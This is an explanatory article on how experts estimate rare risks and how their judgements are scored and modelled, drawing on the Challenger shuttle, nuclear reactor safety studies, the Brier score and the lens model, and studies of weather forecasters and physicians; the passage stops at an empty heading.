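# How experts judge risk when few outcomes have been observed, and how their judgements should be weighted

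## Why rare outcomes make expert judgement necessary and hard to check

Expert judgement, in the study of risk, is a specialist's estimate of a probability or quantity that nobody can yet count or measure. Governments, companies and hospitals ask for such estimates when there are too few outcomes to calculate a frequency. They may want to know how likely a reactor core is to melt in a given year, whether a restless volcano will erupt, or how often a new drug will harm the people who take it. More recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to ask how likely it is that someone will use one of their models to cause a catastrophe. Counting outcomes is also the usual way to check whether an expert was right, so having few outcomes makes expert judgement both necessary and hard to check. Most of what researchers know about this problem comes from weather forecasting, medicine,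 engineering and forecasting tournaments.

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates by people at NASA of the chance of losing a vehicle and its crew. Working engineers put it near 1 in 100, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

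Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, so both groups had 24 safe flights to judge from. If each flight carries the same risk p, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^24, which is 0.786 for a risk of 1 in 100 and 0.9998 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. Dividing the second by the first gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.27, the factor by which the evidence should shift the odds between the two estimates. Someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible before the first flight should have given the managers' figure a probability of 56% after the 24th. A ratio of 20 would have required about 300 safe flights in a row, and the shuttle flew 135 times in total. A loss is much stronger evidence, because 24 safe flights followed by a loss is nearly 800 times as probable at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000.

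Before the accident, anyone choosing between the estimates had to look at other evidence. NASA's range safety officer had reviewed the history of solid-fuel rockets, the type that lifted the shuttle, and found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care could bring it to a little under 1 in 100. The managers answered that those rockets had carried no crew. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) recounts that a contractor had reported a failure rate for earlier solid rockets of between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34, but the committee overseeing the contract chose to assume 1 in 1,000 for each shuttle booster, citing "engineering judgment". A 1985 NASA analysis then gave a fracture of the booster casing or its joints a rating that stood for 1 in 100,000. When a congressional committee asked where such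 numbers came from, NASA's chief engineer said they were based on a review of the design, and that 1 in 100,000 was the design objective.

The two sides also read the same observation in opposite ways. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, to a depth of one-third of their radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, and that because nobody understood the erosion, it might go three times deeper on the next flight.

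Later work supports the engineers but suggests that their estimate of the risk was too low. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at successive milestones and found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12, about eight times the engineers' estimate. At that risk, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row was still 0.12. The recalculation is not an independent test because it draws on the accidents it explains, but it shows how high the risk can be despite a long run of safe flights.

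### Scoring a probability judgement

A probability judgement is a number between 0 and 1 that a person gives for how likely something is, given the available evidence. Researchers use "criterion" for the true state or outcome being judged and "cue" for each piece of evidence. For a shuttle launch, the criterion was whether the vehicle and crew came back. The cues included the history of solid rockets, the eroded seals and the cracks inspectors found in the engines' turbine blades.

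One outcome cannot show that a probability of 1% was wrong, since events with a 1% chance sometimes happen. Researchers therefore assess many judgements together, checking for calibration and discrimination. An expert is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happen. An expert discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to cases in which the event happens than to cases in which it does not. An expert can do either without the other. If it rains on 3 days in 10, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. A forecaster who says 60% before every wet day and 50% before every dry day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

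The most familiar measure that covers both is the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score for weather forecasters that nobody could improve by stating something other than an honest probability. In the form now usual it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

pᵢ is the probability given for case i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores run from 0 to 2. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on today's 0 to 1 scale, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095.

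Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* breaks the score into a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination, plus a term for the difficulty of the task. The difficulty term is the event's overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and the forecaster cannot influence it. In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts and 30 events, the penalty is 0.012, the credit 0.061 and the difficulty 0.249, for a total of 0.199. For an event that happens once in 1,000 cases, the difficulty term falls to 0.000999, so a forecaster with no skill can get a score low enough to look excellent.

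Suppose one expert gives an accident a 1% chance this year, another gives it 0.1%, and no accident happens. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01² = 0.0001 and 0.001² = 0.000001. The second expert scores better by about one ten-thousandth, and does so in every year without an accident, whichever expert is nearer the truth. Each such year favours the second expert's estimate by a likelihood ratio of 1.009. If the accident does happen, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.9980, and the first expert's advantage from that one event offsets about 180 years without an accident.

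The Brier score can favour the worse forecaster when events are rare. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that it penalises experts too little for stating too small a probability. If the true risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000, an expert who calls the accident impossible scores worse than a perfectly informed one by an average of one millionth per case, while an expert who says 1 in 400 scores worse by more than two millionths. Most people who had to plan for the accident would rather have had the estimate of 1 in 400. A logarithmic score fixes this particular fault by setting an infinite penalty on giving an event zero probability, but the penalty applies only if the event occurs.

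Changing the scoring formula cannot make up for missing events, but analysts can calculate in advance how many cases a comparison needs. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends calculating, before looking at the observations, how often two forecasts would receive different scores. Its examples assume an event probability of 0.001 and 2,000 to 20,000 bins, the units into which an earthquake forecast divides its predictions. Few experts on reactors or volcanoes will ever make that many comparable forecasts.

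Discrimination needs its own measure when events are rare. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the Peirce Skill Score, which is the share of events the forecaster warned of minus the share of non-events that drew a false warning. Uninformative forecasts score zero however rare the event is. The score still can't be calculated if there have been no events, because the first share is then undefined.

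### What a run without events allows

A record with no events still gives an upper limit on the risk. If the chance of an event is p on each trial, the chance of n trials with no event is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their operations, and advised using it for n above 30. For the shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger, the rule gives an upper limit of 12.5%, and the exact calculation gives 11.7%. The record was therefore compatible with anything from no risk to a loss about every nine flights.

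The ceiling is often too high to help with a decision. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors have given the new one to 167 patients, and none has reacted. The observed frequency is therefore zero, while the 3/n rule gives a ceiling of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so a hospital can't use either number to decide which agent to use.

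Winkler and colleagues propose stating beforehand how plausible each level of risk is, in a prior distribution, and then updating it with the data from the 167 patients. They start from the old agent's risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. This prior carries as much weight as data from 28 patients. After the 167 uneventful cases, the estimated risk falls to 0.022% and the 95% upper limit to 0.11%. These results still depend on expert judgement. If the same starting estimate had carried the weight of 5,000 patients, the same data would have lowered it only to about 0.145%, nearly seven times the other result. Choosing a prior that supposedly assumes nothing does not solve the problem, since Winkler and colleagues show that the standard candidates put the upper limit anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%.

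Using the upper bound on a test's error rate as a cautious estimate can also mislead, by making a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The 3/n rule puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that maximum gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. A prior chosen after discussions with medical experts gives 5.3%.

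### Three kinds of scarcity

Some rare outcomes recur, such as reactor pump failures, stuck valves and rocket explosions. Benjamin and colleagues count 390 launch failures in 4,378 attempts worldwide between 1957 and 1999. An engineer's estimate can be checked against a count like this. For rarer faults the count grows slowly, but waiting longer or pooling data from many sites will improve the check.

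Other outcomes are common, but experts seldom learn them. A physician who treats every patient she suspects of having pneumonia sees most of them recover, but does not find out which would have recovered untreated. As long as she treats them all, more years of practice will not tell her. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, describe a similar shortage of data in toxicology. Researchers could in principle measure how poisonous a substance is to humans, but for obvious reasons they do not, so experts reason from measurements on other species. In such cases, someone could sometimes collect the missing data by following up patients or running a trial.

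Experts cannot learn directly from outcomes that have never happened. Even the 3/n rule is hard to apply to them, because it assumes n similar trials and people may disagree about what counts as one. No shuttle had been lost before 1986, and no nuclear power station had had a catastrophic accident when American officials first asked for the probability of one.

### The Reactor Safety Study and after

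Early attempts to answer that question relied on opinion and sparse data. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts in 1957 and settled on about one in a million per reactor-year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the disagreement that followed. In the late 1960s, the manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it should at less than 1 in 400 trillion, while the commission's staff put them at 1 in 1,000. The staff also adopted an informal goal of one in ten million for any single accident scenario. Nobody could verify that goal, because by the 3/n rule it would take 30 million reactor-years without an event.

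The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, under the engineer Norman Rasmussen and the commission's Saul Levine, broke the accident into parts that people had observed. Its analysts drew fault trees, diagrams that trace a system's failure back to combinations of failed pumps, valves and power supplies, and event trees, which follow an initial fault forward through the success or failure of each safety system. They assigned each part a probability and combined these to calculate the probability of the accident. Where records of component failures were lacking, experts estimated the probabilities. Goossens and Cooke call it the first study to use expert judgement extensively.

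| Date | Basis | Estimate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Poll of experts, worst-case accident | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Mid-1960s | Limited operating data, major accident | at most 1 in 500 |
| Mid-1960s | Judgement mixed with failure data, major accident | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 1973 | Rasmussen's rough estimate, core melt with serious health effects | 1 in 1,000,000 |
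| 1974 | Draft of the Reactor Safety Study, overall accident probability | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1975 | Reactor Safety Study, core melt | 1 in 20,000 |

The entries do not all describe the same accident, which accounts for some of the spread. Even so, the detailed work led Rasmussen to estimate a much higher risk than he had first guessed. The largest contributions to that risk came from small pipe breaks, human error and faults that disable several safeguards at once, whereas regulators had concentrated on spectacular failures.

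Reviewers criticised the study for stating such uncertain probabilities so confidently, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the new safety regulator, partly withdrew its support. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island melted down after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to the risk. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) credits the accident with rescuing the method. The study's estimate of the total probability, 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, now looks too low, though half a century of operation has not quite ruled it out. Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, which is four times the study's figure. If the study's figure had been correct for all those reactors, three or more accidents would still have had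 a probability of about 4%.

Breaking an accident into parts works only if the analysts list the important ways it can happen. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take the Reactor Safety Study as an inspiration for their field, but they doubt that anyone can list in advance how AI systems could fail in open-ended settings.

Nuclear engineers later formalised how they questioned experts. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large safety study whose first round relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff. After peer reviewers strongly criticised that round, the organisers started again. They trained about 40 outside experts in judging probabilities, interviewed them one at a time, and recorded roughly 1,000 probability distributions. Goossens and Cooke date the first structured procedure for the whole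 process to an NRC study of 1990. Their own guide of 2000 added a test of the experts on questions from their field whose answers the analysts already knew.

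## How researchers measure the weight an expert gives to each piece of evidence

When there are too few outcomes to score an expert, researchers can still study how the expert gets from the evidence to a number. Experts' accounts of their own reasoning often differ from what they do, so researchers can instead analyse their judgements using a method called policy capturing. A researcher collects one expert's judgements of many cases and fits a statistical model to them, which estimates the weight the expert gave to each cue, or piece of evidence.

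### From cases to weights

Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, illustrate the procedure with a study of British bail decisions by Dhami and Ayton. To choose the cues, the researchers read legal guidelines and earlier research, interviewed judges and watched bail hearings. They settled on nine, including the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. They then wrote 41 hypothetical cases in which these cues varied while background details, such as the length of the adjournment, stayed the same. They posted the cases to 81 judges, who decided whether to grant bail, grant it with conditions or keep the defendant in custody, and then ranked the cues by importance. Seven cases were duplicates and the researchers held back another seven to test the finished models, which left 27 for fitting them.

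The researcher then regresses each expert's judgements on the cues. Regression finds the weighted sum of the cues that comes closest to the judgements, in the sense of having the smallest total squared gap:

J = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₖXₖ + e

In the equation J = b₀ + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e, J is the judgement, each X is a cue, each b is the weight on that cue, b₀ is a constant and e is the difference between the judgement and the formula's prediction. Suppose a physician's estimates of the chance of pneumonia fit the formula 5 + 30 × crackles + 15 × fever, in percentage points, where each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Crackling sounds in the lungs then raise the estimate by 30 points if nothing else changes, twice as much as fever does. When cues have different units, such as degrees and years, researchers often rescale the weights by how much each cue varies to make the weights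 comparable.

Researchers use the duplicate cases to check whether the expert gives the same answer to the same evidence. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an average correlation of 0.78 between professionals' first and second judgements, and 0.73 in medicine. A correlation of 1 means two quantities rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no such relation. Because experts' answers vary, no formula that uses only the cues can predict their judgements perfectly. If the variation in the two rounds is independent, a repeat correlation of 0.78 limits the correlation between the judgements and any such formula's predictions to the square root of 0.78, or about 0.88.

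Regressions typically show experts relying on about three cues, but the experts usually report using more. Researchers long took this as a sign that experts have little insight into their own judgement. Reilly and Doherty found more insight when they asked students to pick out their own fitted weights among other people's. In one study 7 of 11 students succeeded, and in another 35 of 77.

Both findings depend on how researchers decide that someone has used a cue. They usually require its weight to be statistically significant, meaning that a weight so far from zero would seldom arise by chance if the true weight were zero. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, objects that a weight can miss this threshold simply because the expert judged too few cases. In one textbook example with six cues and 30 cases, the test had only a 42% chance of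 detecting a weight as large as the one observed. In a study of 26 psychiatrists who decided whether to prescribe a drug based on eight symptoms, the average number of cues "used" was 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0, depending on which of three conventional thresholds the analyst chose. Seven livestock judges appeared to use 10.1 of 11 cues on average when they rated 128 descriptions of pigs, but only 0.9 when they rated eight photographs twice each, even though many cues were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions.

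Reilly and Doherty replaced non-significant weights with zeros, and most of their students said they had looked for the pattern of zeros. The students' success may therefore be partly due to an arbitrary significance threshold. A fitted weight with its margin of error is more informative than a count of the cues an expert used.

### Comparing the expert with the world

To find out whether an expert weighs the evidence well, researchers also regress the criterion on the same cues and compare the resulting formula with the one fitted to the expert's judgements. They call this the lens model, after an analogy in which a person sees a distant object only through the cues it gives off. Egon Brunswik developed it to study visual perception, and Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the original idea to his colleague Fritz Heider.

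The psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to expert judgement in 1955, using a study by his student Todd. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between the clinicians' estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47. The best weighted sum of the four most valid inkblot cues reached only 0.479, so the typical clinician could have gained little by reweighting those cues. When the clinicians could also read what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to 0.64.

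In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues turned the comparison into an equation, which Tucker then simplified:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√((1 − Re²)(1 − Rs²))

- ra is the expert's accuracy, measured as the correlation between the judgements and the criterion.
- Re is the predictability of the environment, the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it.
- Rs is the expert's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces them.
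- G is matching, the correlation between those two weighted sums. It is high when the expert weights the cues much as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if, for example, the expert uses a relevant cue that the researcher left out, or correctly combines cues in a way that a weighted sum cannot express.

The equation holds because each regression splits its variable into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder that does not correlate with any of them. The judgements and the criterion can therefore correlate only through the two sums or through the two remainders. If both variables have a standard deviation of 1, the sums have standard deviations of Re and Rs, and the remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − Re²) and √(1 − Rs²). Multiplying G by the standard deviations of the sums gives one term of the equation,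 and multiplying C by those of the remainders gives the other.

Two of these measures are narrower than their names suggest. Rs measures how well a weighted sum fits an expert's judgements, so an expert who followed a complicated rule perfectly, and therefore always gave identical cases the same answer, could still have a low Rs. ra does not test calibration, because an expert whose probabilities are all twice as high as they should be has the same correlation with outcomes as one whose probabilities are right.

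For example, an expert with G = 0.90, Re = 0.80, Rs = 0.75 and C = 0 has an accuracy of 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54. A formula fitted to the expert's own judgements has the same weights but applies them identically every time, so replacing the expert with the formula raises Rs to 1 and accuracy to 0.72. Psychologists call this replacement "bootstrapping", a term that statisticians use for something else. Correcting the weights as well, so that G is also 1, would raise accuracy only to 0.80.

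If the environment is less predictable, with Re = 0.40, the same expert's accuracy falls to 0.27 and the formula's to 0.36. Even perfect weights reach only 0.40. No one, however experienced, could do better with a weighted sum of those cues, so low accuracy alone does not show that an expert lacks skill. An expert can exceed this limit only by using knowledge outside the formula, which C measures. Such knowledge improves accuracy more when the cues predict little. With Re = 0.40, a C of 0.15 would make the expert as accurate as the formula, while with Re = 0.80 the expert would need a C of 0.45.

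### What five decades of studies found

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled studies that reported these quantities. They found about 200 candidate works and kept the 78 that had a criterion and nearly complete statistics. These works, from 1954 to 2006, covered 259 environments, meaning particular tasks in particular settings. On average, 19 people took part in each environment and made 88 judgements each. The 2007 version was a working paper. The later journal article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 environments, and Dhami and Mumpower give the article's mean accuracy as 0.56. All the averages in the table come from the 2007 version.

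| Environments | Accuracy (ra) | Matching (G) | Predictability (Re) | Consistency (Rs) | C | Model of the judge (G·Re) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Two cues | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Three cues | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| More than three cues | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Novices | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
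| Experts | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

People's judgements had an average accuracy of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for models of the same people. The models usually gained more accuracy by being consistent than they lost by ignoring knowledge outside the formula. The figure of 0.64 may overstate the models' accuracy, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated it from G and Re without testing the formulas on new cases, which they acknowledge is the only real test.

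The average of 0.55 is probably too high for experts at work. Most of the tasks were done in a laboratory, and most let people practise over repeated trials. Mean accuracy was 0.44 in the tasks without practice. Kaufmann and colleagues excluded studies that gave feedback, because managers and physicians seldom get any. Average accuracy across their 49 tasks was 0.39, or 0.45 after corrections for measurement error and other flaws in study design.

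Matching was worse in environments with more than three cues (0.71) than in those with two or three (0.88). Accuracy with more than three cues was significantly lower than with two, but not significantly lower than with three. This matters for practice because all 48 field studies had more than three cues.

Experts were less accurate than novices on average, though not significantly, and their matching was significantly worse. But the two groups mostly judged different tasks, and the experts' tasks were less predictable. When Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for predictability and C, the difference in matching disappeared and experts were more consistent than novices. Kaufmann and colleagues also found little difference between the groups, with a corrected accuracy of 0.47 for experts and 0.46 for students.

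Comparing experts on a single task is a fairer test of experience. Grebstein asked clinicians at three levels of sophistication to estimate the IQs of 30 patients from ten inkblot cues, and concluded that experience did not improve performance. Hammond and his colleagues reanalysed the data with the lens model equation and found that the groups were equally consistent, but that the more sophisticated clinicians gave the cues weights closer to those that best predicted IQ.

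Experts also seem to know things that the formulas leave out. Putting the experts' averages into the equation gives about 0.42 from the weighted cues and 0.06 from C. These figures are approximate because a product of averages differs from an average of products. The experts' extra knowledge would explain why models of experts beat the experts by just 0.01, while models of novices beat the novices by 0.11. However, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, examined 35 studies without feedback and confirmed that models beat judges on average, but found no clear evidence that this advantage depends on expertise. It is therefore uncertain how much an organisation would gain by replacing an experienced expert with a formula fitted to that expert's judgements.

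### Limits of the method

Regression cannot easily separate the effects of cues that rise and fall together. If fever and crackles always occur together in a sample of patients, no analysis can show which of the two influenced the physician. Researchers usually deal with this by writing cases in which the cues vary independently, although this can produce patients no physician would ever meet. They can also choose the measure of weight carefully. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) compares the same 14 people's judgements under three patterns of correlation between cues. The rescaled weights changed from one pattern to another, but the raw weights, which give the change in judgement per unit of the cue, did not change significantly. Raw weights still become less precise as the cues become more correlated. When the other cues account for 90% of the variation in a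 cue, the margin of error on its weight is about three times as wide as it would be if the cues were unrelated.

A formula can also fit an expert's judgements well without describing how the expert thinks. In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues wrote that clinicians' reasoning was nearly identical to regression "both in function and in content". Hammond later admitted that he had overemphasised regression and that nothing in the lens model required it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed simpler rules, called fast and frugal heuristics, in which a judge examines cues one at a time and stops at the first one that decides the question. A judge might compare two defendants on the seriousness of the offence, look at community ties only if the offences are equally serious, and look at previous convictions only if the ties are equal too. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 would put the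 defendants in the same order, because the first cue outweighs the other two combined. A regression could therefore fit this judge's decisions very well while wrongly implying that the judge adds up all three cues.

Dhami and Harries modelled medical practitioners' decisions and found that regressions used 3.13 cues on average, while a sequential rule used 1.22. Beckstead points out that these averages are not comparable, because Dhami and Harries counted cues by significance tests in the regressions and by correct predictions in the sequential rule. He argues that the models should be compared by how well they predict judgements of new cases. That comparison is enough for predicting or replacing an expert, but finding out how the expert reasons requires cases on which the models disagree. For example, if a regression gives three warning signs weights of 3, 2 and 2, the two lesser signs together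 outweigh the main one, whereas under the sequential rule they never do.

Written cases may also differ from the ones experts meet at work. Brunswik argued that researchers should sample cases from the environment they want to generalise to. Dhami and Mumpower report that few have done so, and that Hammond, who promoted the principle, did not always follow it. One solution is to build the cases from records. For a study of 21 highway engineers, Hammond and his colleagues described 40 real highways by ten cues, such as lane width, mostly taken from highway department files. They compared the engineers' safety judgements with seven years of accident rates.

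There is some evidence that written cases understate people's skill. In environments with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.62 when people found or inferred the cue values themselves and 0.46 when researchers supplied them, though the two averages came from different tasks. In an experiment by Gorman, Clover and Doherty, eight students predicted other students' examination results about equally well from interviews and written profiles (correlations of 0.46 and 0.45), but predicted attitudes better from interviews (0.23 compared with 0.05).

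The most serious limit for rare risks is the lack of a criterion. Without one, researchers can estimate an expert's weights, consistency and agreement between repeated judgements, but cannot calculate accuracy, matching, predictability or C. According to Dhami and Mumpower, this one-sided design is the most widely used version of the lens model. The bail study used it, as does any study of hypothetical or future cases. Some researchers substitute another expert's judgement for the missing outcome. Smith, Gilhooly and Walker, for example, compared 40 general practitioners' decisions about antidepressants with those of a guideline expert and found a correlation of 0.53. This correlation measures only agreement, which could come from shared mistakes.

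Having an expert judge the same cases twice can rule out high accuracy. If the two sets of judgements correlate at 0.50, and the variation between them is random, the correlation between the expert's judgements and the actual outcomes cannot exceed the square root of 0.50, or about 0.71. A high correlation between the two sets does not establish accuracy, since an expert can make the same error every time. Before the Challenger accident, policy capturing could have shown how much weight NASA's engineers and managers each gave to eroded seals, but not whose weights were better. All 24 flights had returned safely, and a regression cannot estimate how well evidence predicts an outcome that never varies.

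## What studies of weather forecasters and physicians found

Researchers have fitted formulas to the judgements of many weather forecasters and physicians, who suit the method because they judge large numbers of similar cases. The studies suggest that experts rely mostly on a few cues, although this finding depends partly on how researchers count cues. Experts in the same field also seem to weight the same cues differently, though some forecasters are an exception. The studies also suggest that experts do not always give the same answer to the same evidence, and that their descriptions of how they weight cues are only partly correct.

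### A few cues, added together

*Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) brings together several studies of meteorologists. In one, published by Stewart and colleagues in 1989, meteorologists all forecast hail from the same limited radar information. Stewart and colleagues then tried to reproduce the forecasts with an expert system (a computer program that applies rules meant to capture a specialist's knowledge) and with a weighted sum of the radar cues. The weighted sum came closer to the meteorologists' forecasts and kept most of their skill, but it had an advantage because regression chooses the weights that best fit the forecasts.

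Lusk, Stewart and colleagues next studied microbursts, brief local windstorms that can be fatal to aircraft. Seven forecasters judged the probability that each of 75 hypothetical storms would produce one within 5 to 10 minutes, and they saw 25 of the storms twice. They based their judgements on six warning signs that microburst forecasters had agreed on, such as a descending core, a region of strong radar echo sinking through the storm. For each forecaster, a weighted sum of the six signs accounted for between 68% and 91% of the variation in judgements. Six of the seven gave the descending core the most weight.

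Radiologists often say that the meaning of one sign depends on the others. If so, the effect of a sign on their judgement should vary with the other signs present, which statisticians call an interaction. Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) looked for such interactions in *An Analysis-of-Variance Model for the Assessment of Configural Cue Utilization in Clinical Judgment*. Nine doctors, six of them radiologists and three still in training, judged how likely 96 hypothetical stomach ulcers were to be malignant from signs visible on an X-ray. Even for the doctor who relied most on combinations of signs, the largest interaction accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the judgements.

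General practitioners also seem to use few cues. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) asked them how likely they were to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients. In one task, 33 doctors considered drugs that lower blood fats, and in another, 34 considered drugs that prevent migraine. Each patient description contained 12 or 13 cues, but on average only four influenced a doctor's decisions.

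The count of four is less reliable than the result about interactions, because it depends on the kind of significance test that Beckstead criticised. The evidence supports the narrower claim that an analyst who knows how an expert responds to a few main cues can predict most of that expert's judgements.

### Disagreement between experts in one field

The radiologists agreed poorly about the ulcers, although they all had the same description of each one. The correlations between pairs of radiologists' judgements ranged from −0.11 to 0.83, with a median of 0.38.

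Rheumatologists, who treat joint diseases, show similar disagreement. *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) reviews studies in which doctors judged "paper patients", written sets of clinical measurements. In one study, 56 senior rheumatologists read ten measurements for each of 50 patients, taken before and after a year of treatment, and decided whether the patient had improved by a clinically important amount. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.3, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some doctors thought certain patients were significantly better, while others thought the same patients were significantly worse.

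Experts can disagree because they weight a single cue differently. Two rheumatologists who shared the care of the same patients in one department each judged the severity of disease in 50 cases described on paper. The formula fitted to one doctor's judgements gave great weight to the patient's own overall assessment of the illness, while the formula fitted to the other's gave it none. The doctors had described their approaches in similar terms, so they would have had trouble finding the reason for their disagreements through discussion.

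These differences probably occur in clinics too. Rheumatologists judged real patients and, some weeks later, judged the same patients from their measurements on paper. A typical doctor's two sets of judgements correlated at 0.9.

Disagreement about what to do can also hide agreement about the risk. In another of Harries's studies, 36 general practitioners judged hypothetical patients' risk of heart disease and how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to reduce it. They agreed more about the risk than about the prescription. They prescribed only to patients they considered at high risk, but some held back if, for example, the patient smoked. So a committee that asks its members only whether a risk is acceptable would not learn whether they disagree about its probability.

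#### When experts must read the cues themselves

All of these studies gave the experts the values of the cues. To see what happens when experts must judge the cues themselves, Lusk and Hammond brought back four of the microburst forecasters and showed them radar recordings of six real storms, three of which had produced a microburst. After most of the complete scans of a storm, the forecasters rated the six cues and gave the probability of a microburst, for a total of 25 sets of judgements each. The average correlation between the forecasters' probabilities was 0.49, compared with 0.67 when the same four had judged the hypothetical storms.

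The forecasters disagreed about what the radar readings meant, but they largely agreed on the readings themselves. When three of them recorded the strongest echo at various heights, their readings were within 5 units of each other 93% to 99% of the time.

| Warning sign | Average correlation between forecasters' ratings |
|---|---|
| Converging winds near the cloud base | 0.59 |
| Converging winds above the cloud base | 0.57 |
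| Collapsing storm | 0.47 |
| Notch in the radar echo | 0.44 |
| Rotation | 0.22 |
| Descending core | 0.09 |

Agreement was lowest for the descending core, the sign that most of the forecasters in the earlier study had weighted most heavily. Two experts can therefore agree that a sign is important but reach different probabilities because only one of them thinks it is present.

The number of storms was small, and the fall from 0.67 to 0.49 may have more than one cause. The hypothetical storms covered the whole range of each cue. If the real storms were more alike, the correlations would have been lower even with equally skilled judges. One pair of forecasters agreed more closely on the real storms than on the hypothetical ones (0.88 compared with 0.75), while the fourth forecaster's correlations with the other three were between 0.15 and 0.31.

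The forecasters agreed more on some judgements as they saw more evidence. Over the last three scans of each storm, the correlation between their probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.60. The correlation between their ratings of the descending core rose only from 0.10 to 0.18, while their average confidence in those ratings rose from 63% to 75%. Hammond and Lusk mention that developers had used one of the four forecasters as the expert for a computer system that predicted microbursts. If they had chosen a different forecaster, the system would have made different forecasts.

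#### Where forecasters agree

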